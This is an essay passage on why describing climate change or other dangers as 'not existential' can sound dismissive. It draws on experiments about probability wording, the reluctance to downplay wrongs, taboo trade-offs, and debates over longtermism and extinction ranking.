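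Suppose our listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the speaker means "no urgent action is needed", and that she takes this to exclude catastrophe. If that is what he means, only mild and serious remain, and their probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3 become 0.4 and 0.6. If he means only that humanity will survive, she keeps the literal 0.22, 0.33 and 0.44. Averaging the two gives 0.31 for mild, 0.47 for serious and 0.22 for catastrophic. Before the speaker said anything, she put the chance of catastrophe or worse at 0.5. The literal meaning of his words lowers it only to 0.44, and her guess about his question then cuts it in half. (In a fuller model she would also work out the 50% from what he said.)

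Even this listener thinks climate change will probably be serious. To reach "not serious", she must also believe that a serious problem would call for urgent action. If she does, "no urgent action is needed" leaves only the mild outcome, and the average becomes 0.61, 0.17 and 0.22.

The model's assumption that "serious" rules out "catastrophic" is questionable. I can call a flood serious and then add that it was catastrophic without contradicting myself, so "serious" seems to mean "at least serious". If "serious" and "catastrophic" both work this way and "mild" stays exact, the speaker's choice of words alone lowers the listener's estimate of the chance of catastrophe to 0.36. If every label means "at least", the estimate falls to 0.29. With these meanings, a speaker who expects a catastrophe has several true and alarming labels available, so using none of them is stronger evidence that he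 doesn't expect one.

| How the listener understands "not existential" | Mild | Serious | Catastrophic | Existential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hearing it | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Literally | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0 |
| The speaker could have named the exact level | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0 |
| The same, but "serious" and "catastrophic" mean "at least" | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0 |
| The same, but all labels mean "at least" | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0 |
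| 50% chance it means "no urgent action", excluding catastrophe | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0 |
| The same, excluding serious harm too | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0 |

Listeners who hear "not existential" as "not serious" are adding something to its literal meaning. With exact labels, they add only their own assumption about the question, but with looser labels, the speaker's silence about anything worse also contributes.

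The arithmetic shows which assumptions are enough to produce a dismissive reading, but it can't show that real listeners make them. *Conversational Implicatures* (2025) also questions whether the literal listener belongs in an account of Grice's reasoning, since a speaker would plan for such a listener only in a language that had nothing but literal meaning. The literal listener is best treated as a way to measure how informative a phrase is.

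### What "unlikely" does to readers

Psychologists have tested how people respond to wording similar to "not existential". Phrases for low probabilities differ in directionality, which is whether they draw attention to an event happening ("a small chance") or not happening ("unlikely"). The IPCC's official vocabulary uses "unlikely" for probabilities below 33%. Juanchich and colleagues suspected that this choice makes climate science sound weaker than it is, and ran eight experiments with 4,150 people in all.

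In the first experiment, 301 British residents completed several tasks. They finished sentences such as "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because…" by choosing either that the area is close to the river or that it is far from it. They imagined a scientist in a televised discussion calling a 3 °C rise "unlikely" or "a small possibility", and judged whether this scientist agreed with the other speakers. They also looked at a graph of projected sea-level rise and picked a value that fitted the phrase.

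| Phrase | Average probability it conveyed | Chose a reason against the event | Thought the scientist disagreed with the others | Picked a value outside the projected range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" | 19% | 91% | 53% | 61% |
| "The likelihood is low" | 18% | 86% | 35% | 40% |
| "A small probability" | 15% | 43% | 26% | 21% |
| "A small possibility" | 15% | 21% | 22% | 23% |

A second experiment, with 481 people, compared only "unlikely" and "a small possibility". For "unlikely", 97% chose a reason against the event and 48% thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues, compared with 20% and 22% for "a small possibility". On average, readers put the chance at 24% for "unlikely", slightly higher than the 19% for "a small possibility", so they did not take "unlikely" to mean a smaller chance.

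The finding about disagreement supports the idea that listeners treat a denial as a reply to somebody. It held even when the statement came from the IPCC, which exists to report what scientists agree on. In the fifth experiment, 802 people read an IPCC projection about 3 °C of warming. Those told the warming was "unlikely" guessed that 42 out of 100 climate scientists would agree, while those told it had "a small probability" guessed 59. But in the sixth experiment, the wording did not significantly change perceived agreement when the projected warming was higher than participants expected. Many people presumably don't expect extinction, so calling it unlikely may not make scientists look divided to them.

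The results on concern are weaker than they first appear, because in the fifth experiment the wording made no detectable difference to how concerned people were about the consequences of climate change. The averages on a four-point scale were 2.64 for "unlikely" and 2.66 for "a small probability". One participant said the negative wording could itself cause alarm, because it sounded like a denial of the problem's severity.

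In their sixth experiment, with 873 people, Juanchich and colleagues changed the question and found a clear difference. They asked how much concern and action the statement was meant to trigger, and people gave higher ratings to "a small probability" than to "unlikely". The paper's discussion says that "unlikely" reduced concern, but the experiment shows only that readers thought the writer of "unlikely" wanted them to be less concerned. The only experiment that asked about readers' own concern found no such effect. This distinction matters for someone accused of downplaying, because listeners may resent a speaker for trying to calm them down without becoming any calmer.

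An earlier study, *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust* (Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota, 2020), looked at how people act on such phrases. Its 55 participants played landslide experts, and each decided 48 times whether to evacuate an area. A correct evacuation earned 20 points, a needless one lost 5, and staying put before a landslide lost 50. Evacuating therefore gave a higher expected score whenever the chance of a landslide was above about one in fifteen.

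At every level of risk, people evacuated more often after positive phrases such as "a small probability" than after negative ones such as "unlikely". They stayed put before a landslide in 6% of decisions with positive phrases and 11% with negative ones. They evacuated needlessly in 31% of decisions with positive phrases and 17% with negative ones. The positive phrases led to more mistakes overall but a higher score, because missing a landslide lowered the score much more than evacuating needlessly. If needless evacuations had lowered the score more, the negative phrases could have led to the higher score.

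The same participants then imagined that a community had stayed put because of a forecast and that a landslide had caused many casualties. If the forecast had used a negative phrase, they blamed the forecaster more and said they would trust the forecaster less in future. Someone who calls a famine with a billion deaths "unlikely" might later be judged the same way. But participants found the negative phrases more useful for making decisions when the probability was low.

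All of these experiments tested phrases about probability. "Human extinction is unlikely" is also about probability, but "climate change is not existential" is about how severe the harm will be. The closest wording Juanchich and colleagues tested was "it is likely that global warming will not reach 3 °C". Readers guessed that 40 out of 100 scientists would agree with it, about as few as for "unlikely". This suggests that denying an outcome can have a similar effect to calling it improbable.

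Still, warming that does not reach 3 °C is just less warming, whereas climate change that does not end humanity could mean anything from a mild nuisance to billions of deaths. An experiment could show which of these outcomes readers think of by having them read "not existential" and then asking how many deaths they now expect.

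## Why ranking one harm below another can look like bad character

When Hinton ranked Gebru's concerns below his own, Whittaker concluded that he was a rich man who didn't mind harms that would never reach him. Inferring "this person doesn't care" from "this is less bad than that" goes further than inferring that the harm is small. The best evidence on the inference about character comes from experiments about crime.

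In *Reluctance to Downplay*, Geiser, Silver and Small (2025) ran seven experiments with 6,075 American adults. They suspected that people would rather call a stabbing worse than a punch than call a punch less bad than a stabbing, although both statements rank the two attacks the same way. They call it scaling up to say the greater wrong is worse, and scaling down to say the lesser wrong is less bad.

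### Scaling up and scaling down

In the first experiment, 1,168 people judged two real cases. More than 80 women had accused the film producer Harvey Weinstein of violent sexual assault, and five had accused the comedian Louis CK of milder sexual misconduct. Participants chose a punishment for each man, from 0 (none) to 10 (the death penalty). Some read about Louis CK first and scaled up for Weinstein, while the others read about Weinstein first and scaled down for Louis CK. The average gap between the two punishments was 2.93 points when people scaled up and 2.09 when they scaled down. Only 6% of those scaling up gave both men the same punishment, compared with 17% of those scaling down.

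In two more experiments, people gave prison sentences for pairs of crimes. When the crimes differed only in scale, such as a knife attack on one person or on two, people who scaled up added 6.5 years on average, but those who scaled down took off only 2.3. People scaling down gave both crimes the same sentence 63% of the time, compared with 23% for people scaling up. A sentence has no upper limit, which leaves more room to go up than down, so Geiser and colleagues also had people rate punishment from 1 to 11. Most people started above the middle of this scale and had more room to go down, yet people still moved further when scaling up.

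To rule out the possibility that anger at the worse crime had spilled over onto the next one, the researchers showed 593 people both crimes side by side. People answered "equal" 35% of the time when asked which crime deserved more punishment, but 60% of the time when asked which deserved less. They picked the wrong crime in fewer than 2% of answers to either question, so the word "less" had not confused them.

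The next experiment described two drunk drivers, one who killed one pedestrian and one who killed three. The 1,573 participants gave either their own view or a prediction of what a court would do. Among those giving their own view, the share who thought the drivers should get equal punishment rose from 27% with the "more" question to 46% with the "less" question. Among those predicting a court's decision, it rose only from 13% to 17%, which could have been chance. People could evidently see the difference between one death and three, but many didn't want to endorse a lighter punishment themselves. Geiser and colleagues admit that personal verdicts may also differ from predictions because they are more subjective.

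The reluctance also depended on the crime. One group rated how bad a person would have to be not to care about each of twelve kinds of wrongdoing, and another group compared cases with one victim to cases with three. Switching the wording from "more" to "less" raised the share of "equal" answers by 25 percentage points for school shootings and by 4 points for dented cars. The ratings of bad character predicted these differences better than ratings of how harmful or how intentional the acts were.

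Part of the effect may still come from ordinary language. It sounds odd to call K2 "less tall" than Everest, even though the comparison doesn't reflect on anyone's character. If people avoid "less bad" for the same reason, they may be avoiding a misleading phrase rather than protecting their reputation. The drunk-driver experiment is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

### What observers made of the speaker

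The last experiment tested whether others think worse of people who scale down. Its 785 participants read about someone discussing two celebrities with acquaintances. Celebrity A was accused of sexually assaulting four women, and Celebrity B of assaulting 30 women and girls, some as young as 14. An acquaintance asked either whether B deserved more punishment than A or whether A deserved less than B. Participants then rated the person who answered on a scale from 1 to 7.

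| The person's answer | Moral | Cares about women's rights | Concerned about sexual misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| B deserves much more punishment | 5.51 | 5.46 | 5.91 |
| B doesn't deserve any more | 3.58 | 3.59 | 3.54 |
| A deserves much less punishment | 4.42 | 4.14 | 4.44 |
| A doesn't deserve any less | 5.16 | 5.40 | 5.78 |

Observers rated a speaker about a point lower on the morality scale for saying that A deserved much less punishment than for saying that B deserved much more, although both statements rank the two men the same way. They didn't object to ranking itself, since they gave their lowest scores to the person who refused to say that B deserved more. The speaker who said A deserved much less still scored 4.42, slightly above the middle of the scale. "Much less punishment" also sounds like a plea for leniency, and a speaker who had first called both men's conduct appalling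 might have scored higher.

A speaker who says "climate change is not existential" scales down from the worst outcome. The speaker could instead scale up, by saying that extinction would be even worse than a climate disaster that killed a billion people. If the finding about crimes also holds for risks, scaling up should damage the speaker's reputation less.

### From crimes to risks

Geiser and colleagues didn't test risks. They only suggest that future research might look for a similar pattern in sympathy for victims of natural disasters.

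Climate change and AI do have victims, which seems to matter. According to *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm*, Americans turn health issues into moral ones largely when they think somebody's behaviour harms other people. Blame is harder to assign than in a criminal case, because a century of emissions from billions of people can make a flood worse, and no court could punish them all. The effect doesn't require deliberate harm, though. Participants rated vehicular manslaughter as much less intentional than burglary, but it produced the third-largest asymmetry of the twelve. Still, every case in the experiments had a particular person to punish. I therefore expect the effect to be strongest among listeners who blame someone in particular, such as oil or AI companies, because to them a low estimate of the danger can sound like leniency towards the culprit.

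People can also treat an estimate of risk as a moral judgment. A study quoted by Econlib found that people overestimate the danger to children whose parents leave them alone, partly because they disapprove of the parents. If listeners raise their estimates to match their disapproval, someone who gives a lower figure may seem to disapprove less.

The biggest difference is that "climate change will not end humanity" is a prediction, and people showed no clear reluctance to scale down when they predicted a court's decision. A scientist may therefore say it without feeling that she is excusing anyone, but her listeners may think she is. Geiser and colleagues asked another 393 people how much such answers would reveal about a person's moral character. On a scale from 0 to 10, personal verdicts averaged 8.0 and predictions 7.0, so people thought even a prediction revealed a lot.

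Public debate probably strengthens the effect. The participants answered online surveys, while politicians and scientists speak in front of allies and rivals. USC Marshall's *New Study Explores People's Reluctance to Downplay Moral Transgressions* describes how people discussing a scandal have an incentive to match or exceed each other's outrage. If everyone does so, the group judges more harshly than its members would have alone. The experiments didn't test this either.

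Politics also affects who takes offence. In research on Covid-19 that Fan Xuan Chen described to the University of Illinois, very conservative people were less outraged than liberals by arguments against restrictions. When a scientist challenged a state's decision to keep businesses open, conservatives were more outraged than liberals. These disputes are closer to those over climate and AI than a sexual assault case is. The findings suggest that a speaker's reputation suffers most among people who already support the policy the speaker challenges.

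### Trade-offs people refuse to make

Some comparisons cause offence whatever answer the speaker gives. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) examines "sacred values", which a community treats as too important to weigh against ordinary goods. Weighing a life against money is a taboo trade-off, while weighing one life against another is a tragic trade-off.

In one of their experiments, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital director. In the taboo version, he could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or use it for equipment and salaries. Participants' outrage at Robert, on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged 1.51 if he quickly chose to save Johnny and 3.43 if he made the same choice after long thought. People held his hesitation against him even though he had done the right thing. When he thought for a long time and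 then kept the money for the hospital, outrage reached 5.71.

In the tragic version, a single liver could save either Johnny or another boy. People preferred a director who agonised over the choice. Their outrage averaged 3.18 when he decided slowly and 4.37 when he decided quickly, and it depended little on which boy he saved.

A listener who hears "not existential" may expect the next sentence to be about what climate policy costs. The phrase can then sound like the start of a taboo trade-off of lives for money, even though it doesn't put a price on anybody's life. In *Thinking the unthinkable*, Tetlock (2003) reports that people often accept such trade-offs once someone presents them as routine or tragic. A speaker who wants to move money from one danger to another might therefore meet less anger by naming the people the money would save than by complaining about the expense. Naming them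 can make the comparison more honest by showing who gains and who loses, but it can also disguise a plan to save money.

Communities also differ in what they treat as taboo. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked political activists about buying and selling things such as votes, body organs and adoption rights. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, but libertarians barely minded. The study included only twelve libertarians, though the gap was large. Similarly, effective altruists and economists who compare causes of death as part of their work, and philosophers who rank catastrophes, may not notice that they have offended anyone.

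### Blame for warning too little or too much

Listeners may also be suspicious because they think too little warning is worse than too much. In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila after months of small tremors. Scientists on a government commission had told the public there was no evidence that such tremors could predict a large earthquake. As *Distributing epistemic and practical risks* recounts, this was correct, but in 2012 a court sentenced six of the commission's members to prison. They were accused of misleading the public with their advice, not of failing to predict the earthquake. An appeals court cleared the scientists in 2014.

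Little research directly compares blame for missing a disaster with blame for raising a false alarm. The landslide experiment by Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota instead compared blame for two ways of wording a forecast. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* assigns invented scores to a forecaster's embarrassment, with 100 points for giving the lowest warning before severe weather and 70 for giving the highest before very mild weather. These scores illustrate how a forecaster might adjust a warning to protect herself.

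False alarms can also make people less likely to follow advice. In an experiment on salting icy roads, reported in PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, people were less likely to follow advice when 68% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 64% were, though the effect was moderate. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) described earlier research on how errors affect responses to tornado warnings as incomplete and inconclusive.

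People who warn of danger can also seem more competent, though not necessarily kinder. In *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence*, Boyer and Parren (2015) showed people pairs of texts that were nearly identical, except that only one mentioned a danger. For a trek in the Amazon, 73% thought the author who mentioned burns from leeches was more competent, and 22% chose the other. In a later experiment, people again thought authors who mentioned dangers were more competent, but also less pleasant and not clearly more honest. So someone who says "not existential" next to someone who predicts extinction may look less knowledgeable, which is a different problem from seeming heartless. However, leeches are a small danger, and none of the texts denied that they were there.

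If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to blame a speaker who had wrongly ruled it out. People can hold speakers responsible for that mistake only beforehand, when the only evidence is how they talk. A disaster that killed a billion people would leave many survivors, who might blame a speaker for having said "not existential" even though she was right.

### When the suspicion is reasonable

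Listeners have good reasons to be suspicious of talk that seems to minimise a harm. *Our predictions about future events affect people's impressions*, from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), reports that people infer what forecasters want from what they forecast, and that they are sometimes right, because preferences do influence forecasts. Someone who doesn't want to pay for climate policy has a motive to expect mild damage. Listeners also have reason to fear the effect on others, because people often neglect unlikely disasters. *High impact low probability events* gives the example of homeowners in flood-prone areas who don't buy flood insurance.

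A listener who correctly understands the remark that climate change is "not existential" can still have reason to suspect that the speaker wants governments to do nothing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 out of 100 people who speak publicly about climate change want governments to do nothing, and that 60% of those 30 volunteer that it is "not existential", compared with 20% of the other 70. Then 18 of the 32 people who say it want inaction, so hearing the phrase should raise the listener's estimate that the speaker wants inaction from 30% to 56%.

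If an interviewer asks whether climate change will end humanity, a listener learns much less from the remark, because most people who think the answer is no will say so. Suppose that 90% of those who want inaction and 80% of the others answer no. The listener's estimate of the chance that the speaker wants inaction then rises only from 30% to 33%. Observers in the experiment with the two celebrities rated the speaker lower even though an acquaintance had asked for the comparison, which suggests that people don't take enough account of whether the speaker was asked.

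Wanting inaction is also different from not caring. A man may oppose a carbon tax because he thinks it will make poor families poorer. If he is wrong, his mistake is about economics. To conclude that he has a bad character, the listener needs evidence about his motives, such as whether he ever supports anything that would help the people at risk.

People are not very generous when they lack such evidence. In nine experiments, Hester, Payne and Gray, in *Promiscuous condemnation*, found that people tend to assume ambiguous actions are immoral. *Moral grandstanding and the norms of moral discourse* argues that people should by default avoid concluding that others are grandstanding, which roughly means moralising to impress. Group loyalties and missing context, especially on social media, make such judgments unreliable, and they also affect judgments about who is minimising. People may also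 worry too much that a true statement will do harm. Two studies described in Penn Today's *Public may overestimate pushback against controversial research findings* suggest that people overestimate how far research findings will increase support for harmful actions.

If there is a 56% chance that somebody wants inaction, it makes sense to ask what they think governments should do, but not to denounce them in public, because 14 of the 32 people who used the phrase would not deserve it.

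### How honest speakers fall silent

If listeners still denounce people who say "not existential", speakers who want action will learn to avoid the phrase, and the listeners' suspicion will become more accurate as a result. Suppose the share of these speakers who volunteer the phrase falls from 20% to 5%, while those who want inaction use it as often as before. The number who use it and want action falls from 14 to 3.5, and the chance that someone who uses it wants inaction rises from 56% to 84%.

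Nobody knows how often this happens with climate change or AI. *Key Points from Our Paper on Scientists Censoring Science* cites a survey of American university staff in which 34% said peers had pressured them to avoid controversial research, and between 4% and 11% reported being disciplined or threatened with discipline over their teaching or research. The survey covered academics in general, not just those who work on climate change or AI, and people under pressure may still speak. *Fauci in the jaws of a new inquisition*, an opinion piece about the congressional hearing on Anthony Fauci, who advised the US government during the Covid-19 pandemic, predicts that the best experts will stop advising governments if their statements might later be used as evidence of a crime. Pressure can also silence people who fear the worst, and Kemp and colleagues think some climate scientists avoid extreme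 scenarios for fear of seeming alarmist.

Climate scientists' silence does the most harm to people who believe that humanity is doomed. They might believe a climate scientist who said it isn't. If scientists are afraid to say so, these people will hear it mainly from opponents of climate action, whom they have good reason to distrust.

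## When moral theory ranks other catastrophes far below extinction

Some people who call a danger less than existential also think it matters far less than extinction would. The British philosopher Derek Parfit made the best-known argument for that ranking.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which difference is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

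His reason was how long the future could last. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If civilisation's whole possible history lasted a day, everything so far would take up less than a second. Survivors of the first war could still continue that history, but the second war would leave no survivors.

Parfit named two groups who would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness, would agree because extinction would prevent all the happiness that future people would have had. People who care little about sums of happiness and most about science, art and progress towards a just world would agree because the highest achievements in these areas probably lie in the future.

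### How the number of future people decides the result

Suppose that 8 billion people are alive and that a life someone never gets to live counts as much as a life cut short. Suppose also that humanity recovers fully from the first war, so that as many people live in later centuries as would have lived without it. Then 7.92 billion lives are lost in total because of the first war. The second war adds the loss of the remaining 80 million people and everyone who would have been born later.

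| Possible future people | Lives lost between peace and the first war | Further lives lost in the second war | Which step is bigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None counted | 7.92 billion | 0.08 billion | The first, 99 times over |
| 7.84 billion | 7.92 billion | 7.92 billion | Neither |
| 100 billion | 7.92 billion | 100.08 billion | The second, about 13 times over |
| 10 million billion | 7.92 billion | About 10 million billion | The second, over a million times |

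The two steps are equal with only 7.84 billion future people, about as many as are born in sixty years at today's rate. The last row uses a figure that Bostrom considered conservative in his 2013 paper. With that many future people, even someone who counts a future life as a millionth of a present one will find the second step bigger.

The same arithmetic applies to a climate disaster that kills a billion people but from which humanity recovers. If 10 million billion lives lie ahead, a billion deaths are as bad as a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction.

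*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* sets out the three premises of this reasoning: the expected future population is enormous, future lives will be good on average, and it is better if more good lives exist. Someone who thinks we should improve people's lives, but have no duty to create more happy people, will reject the third premise and stay in the table's first row. The first premise is also open to doubt. If humanity faced a 10% chance of extinction in every century, it could expect to survive only about nine more. At today's birth rate, the second step would then be around 15 times as big as the first, far less than a million times.

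Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Many longtermists rely on an argument like this one, though some care more about preventing future suffering than about how many people will exist. The strongest versions give little weight to the near term. The Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill wrote that in a first evaluation of an action, one can often "simply ignore" its effects over the next 100 or even 1,000 years, and that those effects would be "little more than tie-breakers". Most people whom climate change will hurt in this century or the next will live within that period.

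### "Mere ripples"

The most notorious statement of the ranking is in Bostrom's 2002 paper, which argues that people are badly prepared for existential risks because they have never had the chance to learn from one. Bostrom argued that humanity learned to handle danger by trial and error, from disasters such as Chernobyl, the world wars, smallpox, the Black Death and AIDS. He wrote that, "tragic as such events are to the people immediately affected", from the perspective of humankind as a whole even the worst are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He added that these disasters had made little difference to how much people have suffered or enjoyed life overall, and had not settled what will eventually become of humanity.

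Bostrom makes the remark to explain why experience is a poor guide to extinction, and he says in the same paper that a disaster humanity can recover from may still be very serious. His claim about humanity's fate is plausible, since the species survived all of these events. His claim about suffering is true only relative to the total across all of human history. He could have made his argument without the word "mere", and the sentence also sounds dismissive because he put the tragedy first and the ripples last.

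Émile Torres, a philosopher and former visiting scholar at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, attacked this way of thinking in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021). The article begins with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on existential risk. He had told CNBC that climate change would not be an existential risk "unless there's a runaway scenario". Torres first considers that Tallinn may be a very rich man dismissing a threat that won't reach him, the same explanation Whittaker gave for Hinton's remark, but suspects a deeper cause. Torres argues that longtermism gives its followers a "moral excuse" to minimise any atrocity that humanity would survive.

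Torres takes an example from Greaves and MacAskill. If 100 trillion people are yet to live, then lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point saves a million lives in expectation. Torres imagines the two philosophers choosing between two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that lowers the risk of extinction by this amount. By their reasoning, the two options are equally good, so they would have to toss a coin.

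The article's most damaging evidence comes from a 2013 dissertation by the longtermist Nick Beckstead. He wrote that, by ordinary humanitarian standards, saving a life in a poor country is about as important as saving one in a rich country. But he argued that saving a life in a rich country does more for the far future because rich countries innovate more, and he found it more plausible that doing so is "substantially more important". This reasoning ranks people as well as disasters, and the people most exposed to climate change rank lowest.

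Tallinn's remark is much weaker evidence, because it is a claim about the climate that even someone who thinks longtermism is monstrous could accept. It is close to what the estimates by Ord, Halstead and 80,000 Hours imply. Torres also quotes Bostrom calling the reduction of existential risk "priority number one, two, three, and four". *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* objects that the quotation omits the start of the sentence, which limits the claim to standard utilitarians. That correction is fair, because describing what a theory requires is different from endorsing it. But it doesn't apply to Bostrom's warning, in his own voice, against frittering money away on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". The philosopher Peter Singer, who is sympathetic to effective altruism, called that harsh language for donations to the global poor.

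### Ranking a harm low without denying it

Torres (2022), in *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change*, went further and claimed that 80,000 Hours and Halstead leave readers with a "rosy picture of the climate crisis". A reader replied in the comments by quoting both. 80,000 Hours says warming could "put millions into poverty" and destabilise society, and Halstead calls it "one of the most important problems in the world".

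These quotations show that "rosy" is the wrong word, but they don't refute the charge of indifference, because someone can call a problem terrible every year and never spend anything on it. When the budget is limited, the second priority may get nothing.

It therefore matters why a speaker ranks climate change lower. Halstead's stated reason is that engineered viruses, AI and nuclear war are so neglected that extra work on them does more good. That reason doesn't imply indifference to climate change, just as a charity that stops sending mosquito nets to a district where everyone already has one isn't indifferent to malaria. If neglect is the reason, the ranking should change once enough money has gone to the other dangers. A speaker who ranks climate change lower because of the 10 million billion people to come would need to see a far bigger change in spending before putting it first.

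A ranking can also make people careless about the harms they put lower down. MacAskill guesses that farming would still be possible after 15 °C of warming because the heat would not kill the crops in most regions. Another comment on Torres objects that maize and rice plants die at around 45–47 °C but lose nearly all their yield at 30–34 °C if the heat comes while they flower. If that is right, MacAskill considered whether the plants would survive but overlooked whether they would produce enough food. The mistake may have nothing to do with his moral views, but it is easy to make when your main question is whether humanity survives.

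Another reply is that disasters short of extinction make extinction more likely. 80,000 Hours guesses that climate change has about a one-in-10,000 chance of causing extinction by worsening other dangers. If extinction would prevent 10 million billion future lives, that chance amounts to an expected loss of a trillion lives, a thousand times the death toll of a disaster that kills a billion people. A longtermist who accepts both numbers has a very strong reason to fight climate change.

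But on this reply, a longtermist has much more reason to prevent some disasters than others. A famine in Pakistan might contribute to a nuclear war, whereas the flooding of the Maldives almost certainly would not. The people of the Maldives still count, but only for their own lives, which add very little to this calculation. Other risks may also count for more than climate change as a whole. Ord puts the existential risk from AI over the next century at one in ten, a hundred times his figure for climate change.

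### The case from people alive now

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They consider events that would kill at least 5 billion people. Ord's estimates for the next hundred years are 10% for AI, 5% for a full-scale nuclear war and 3% for engineered pandemics, which Shulman and Thornley combine into a risk of at least 17%, or about 1.85% per decade. On these figures, an American's chance of dying in such an event over the next ten years is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

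They propose a package of measures that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the Department of Transportation's lowest value, the benefit is worth $1.27 trillion. Because the benefit might come only at the end of the decade, they discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and their share is worth $517 billion, still more than the cost.

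The weak point is the figure of 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgment rather than a measurement. At 0.06 points, the benefit would fall to $388 billion and the package would fail this test. But Shulman and Thornley chose all their assumptions to be cautious, and they think 0.5 points is a better estimate. If we use that estimate, value a life at the Department's main figure of $11.8 million, and apply a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. With only the last two changes, the benefits would still be about four times the cost.

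By this calculation, a war that kills 99% of people is almost as bad as one that kills everyone (first row of the table above). So a person can campaign against AI catastrophe or engineered pandemics without believing that survivable disasters matter little, and listeners can't infer a longtermist ranking from the cause a speaker chooses.

The calculation doesn't rebut Torres's charge against those who do hold that ranking. Shulman and Thornley agree with part of the charge. They say the longtermist argument "overshoots", because a government that followed it would impose extreme sacrifices on living people for minuscule reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley think voters would never accept this, and they want longtermists to commit to ordinary cost-benefit analysis in politics.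 Their package also does little for the people Torres worries about most. It doesn't target climate change, and the headline figures count only American lives, although they say that saving foreigners is a further reason to act.

### What most people think about extinction

Parfit guessed that most people would disagree with him, and Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, found that he was right. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of the world's population and one that kills everyone. They chose 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Most people ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked them which difference was greater, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third. They counted people who chose the latter as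 finding extinction "uniquely bad".

In the main experiment, with 1,251 British participants, some people saw one of four changed versions. In one, the catastrophes killed zebras. In another, they left people unable to have children. In the third, the researchers reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences and explained that humanity could recover from anything short of extinction. In the last, they said that any survivors' descendants would enjoy a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The researchers repeated all the versions with 855 Americans and two of them with 196 Oxford students. They also tested 71 people, recruited largely through effective altruism channels, who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause.

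| Share who found extinction uniquely bad | Original question | Zebras | Sterilisation | Long-term reminder | Very good future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23% | 44% | 47% | 50% | 77% |
| American public | 19% | 35% | 29% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | – | – | – | 77% |
| People focused on existential risk | 86% | – | – | – | 95% |

The American results repeated the British pattern except for sterilisation, where the difference from the original question could have been due to chance. The same team ran all of these studies.

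Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and forget the long term. The zebra result supports the first half of this conclusion, because more people attended to the loss of the species when the dead were not human. The reminder result only partly supports the second half. After reading the reminder, half of the British participants and most of the Americans still thought the first difference was at least as great as the second. Some of them may have thought about the future and decided that it mattered less than 6 billion deaths, or doubted that it would be good.

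In the zebra experiment, people were more likely to agree with Parfit when they presumably felt less for the victims. This might seem to support Torres, but the experiment changed who the victims were and did not measure anyone's compassion, so it can't show that people who agree with Parfit about humans care less about the dead.

The gap between 86% and about 20% helps explain why the two sides misunderstand each other. People who work on existential risk see the line between extinction and everything else as the most important one, so pointing out that a danger falls below it seems useful to them. Most other people think a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity is already close to the worst thing imaginable, and they may see no reason to insist on the line except to make the danger sound smaller.

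In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people whether extinction would be bad at all, rather than repeating Parfit's comparison. Between 66% and 70% said it would be in two American samples and one Chinese sample, compared with 78% of Americans in the earlier research, which had not offered "neither good nor bad" as an answer. When 251 Americans ranked eight issues by their importance to society, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Yet in another American sample, the median participant wanted 11% of the world's income to go towards preventing it. It would be wrong to accuse people of indifference to extinction because they put healthcare first, and longtermists who put extinction first can claim the same benefit of the doubt about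 climate change.

### What a low ranking reveals about a speaker

The suspicion is fair when a speaker gives the size of the future as a reason not to help living people. If someone argues that a billion deaths need not worry us much because trillions of people may yet be born, the suspicion follows directly from what they said. Beckstead's passage on rich and poor countries and Bostrom's on feel-good projects both come close to this argument.

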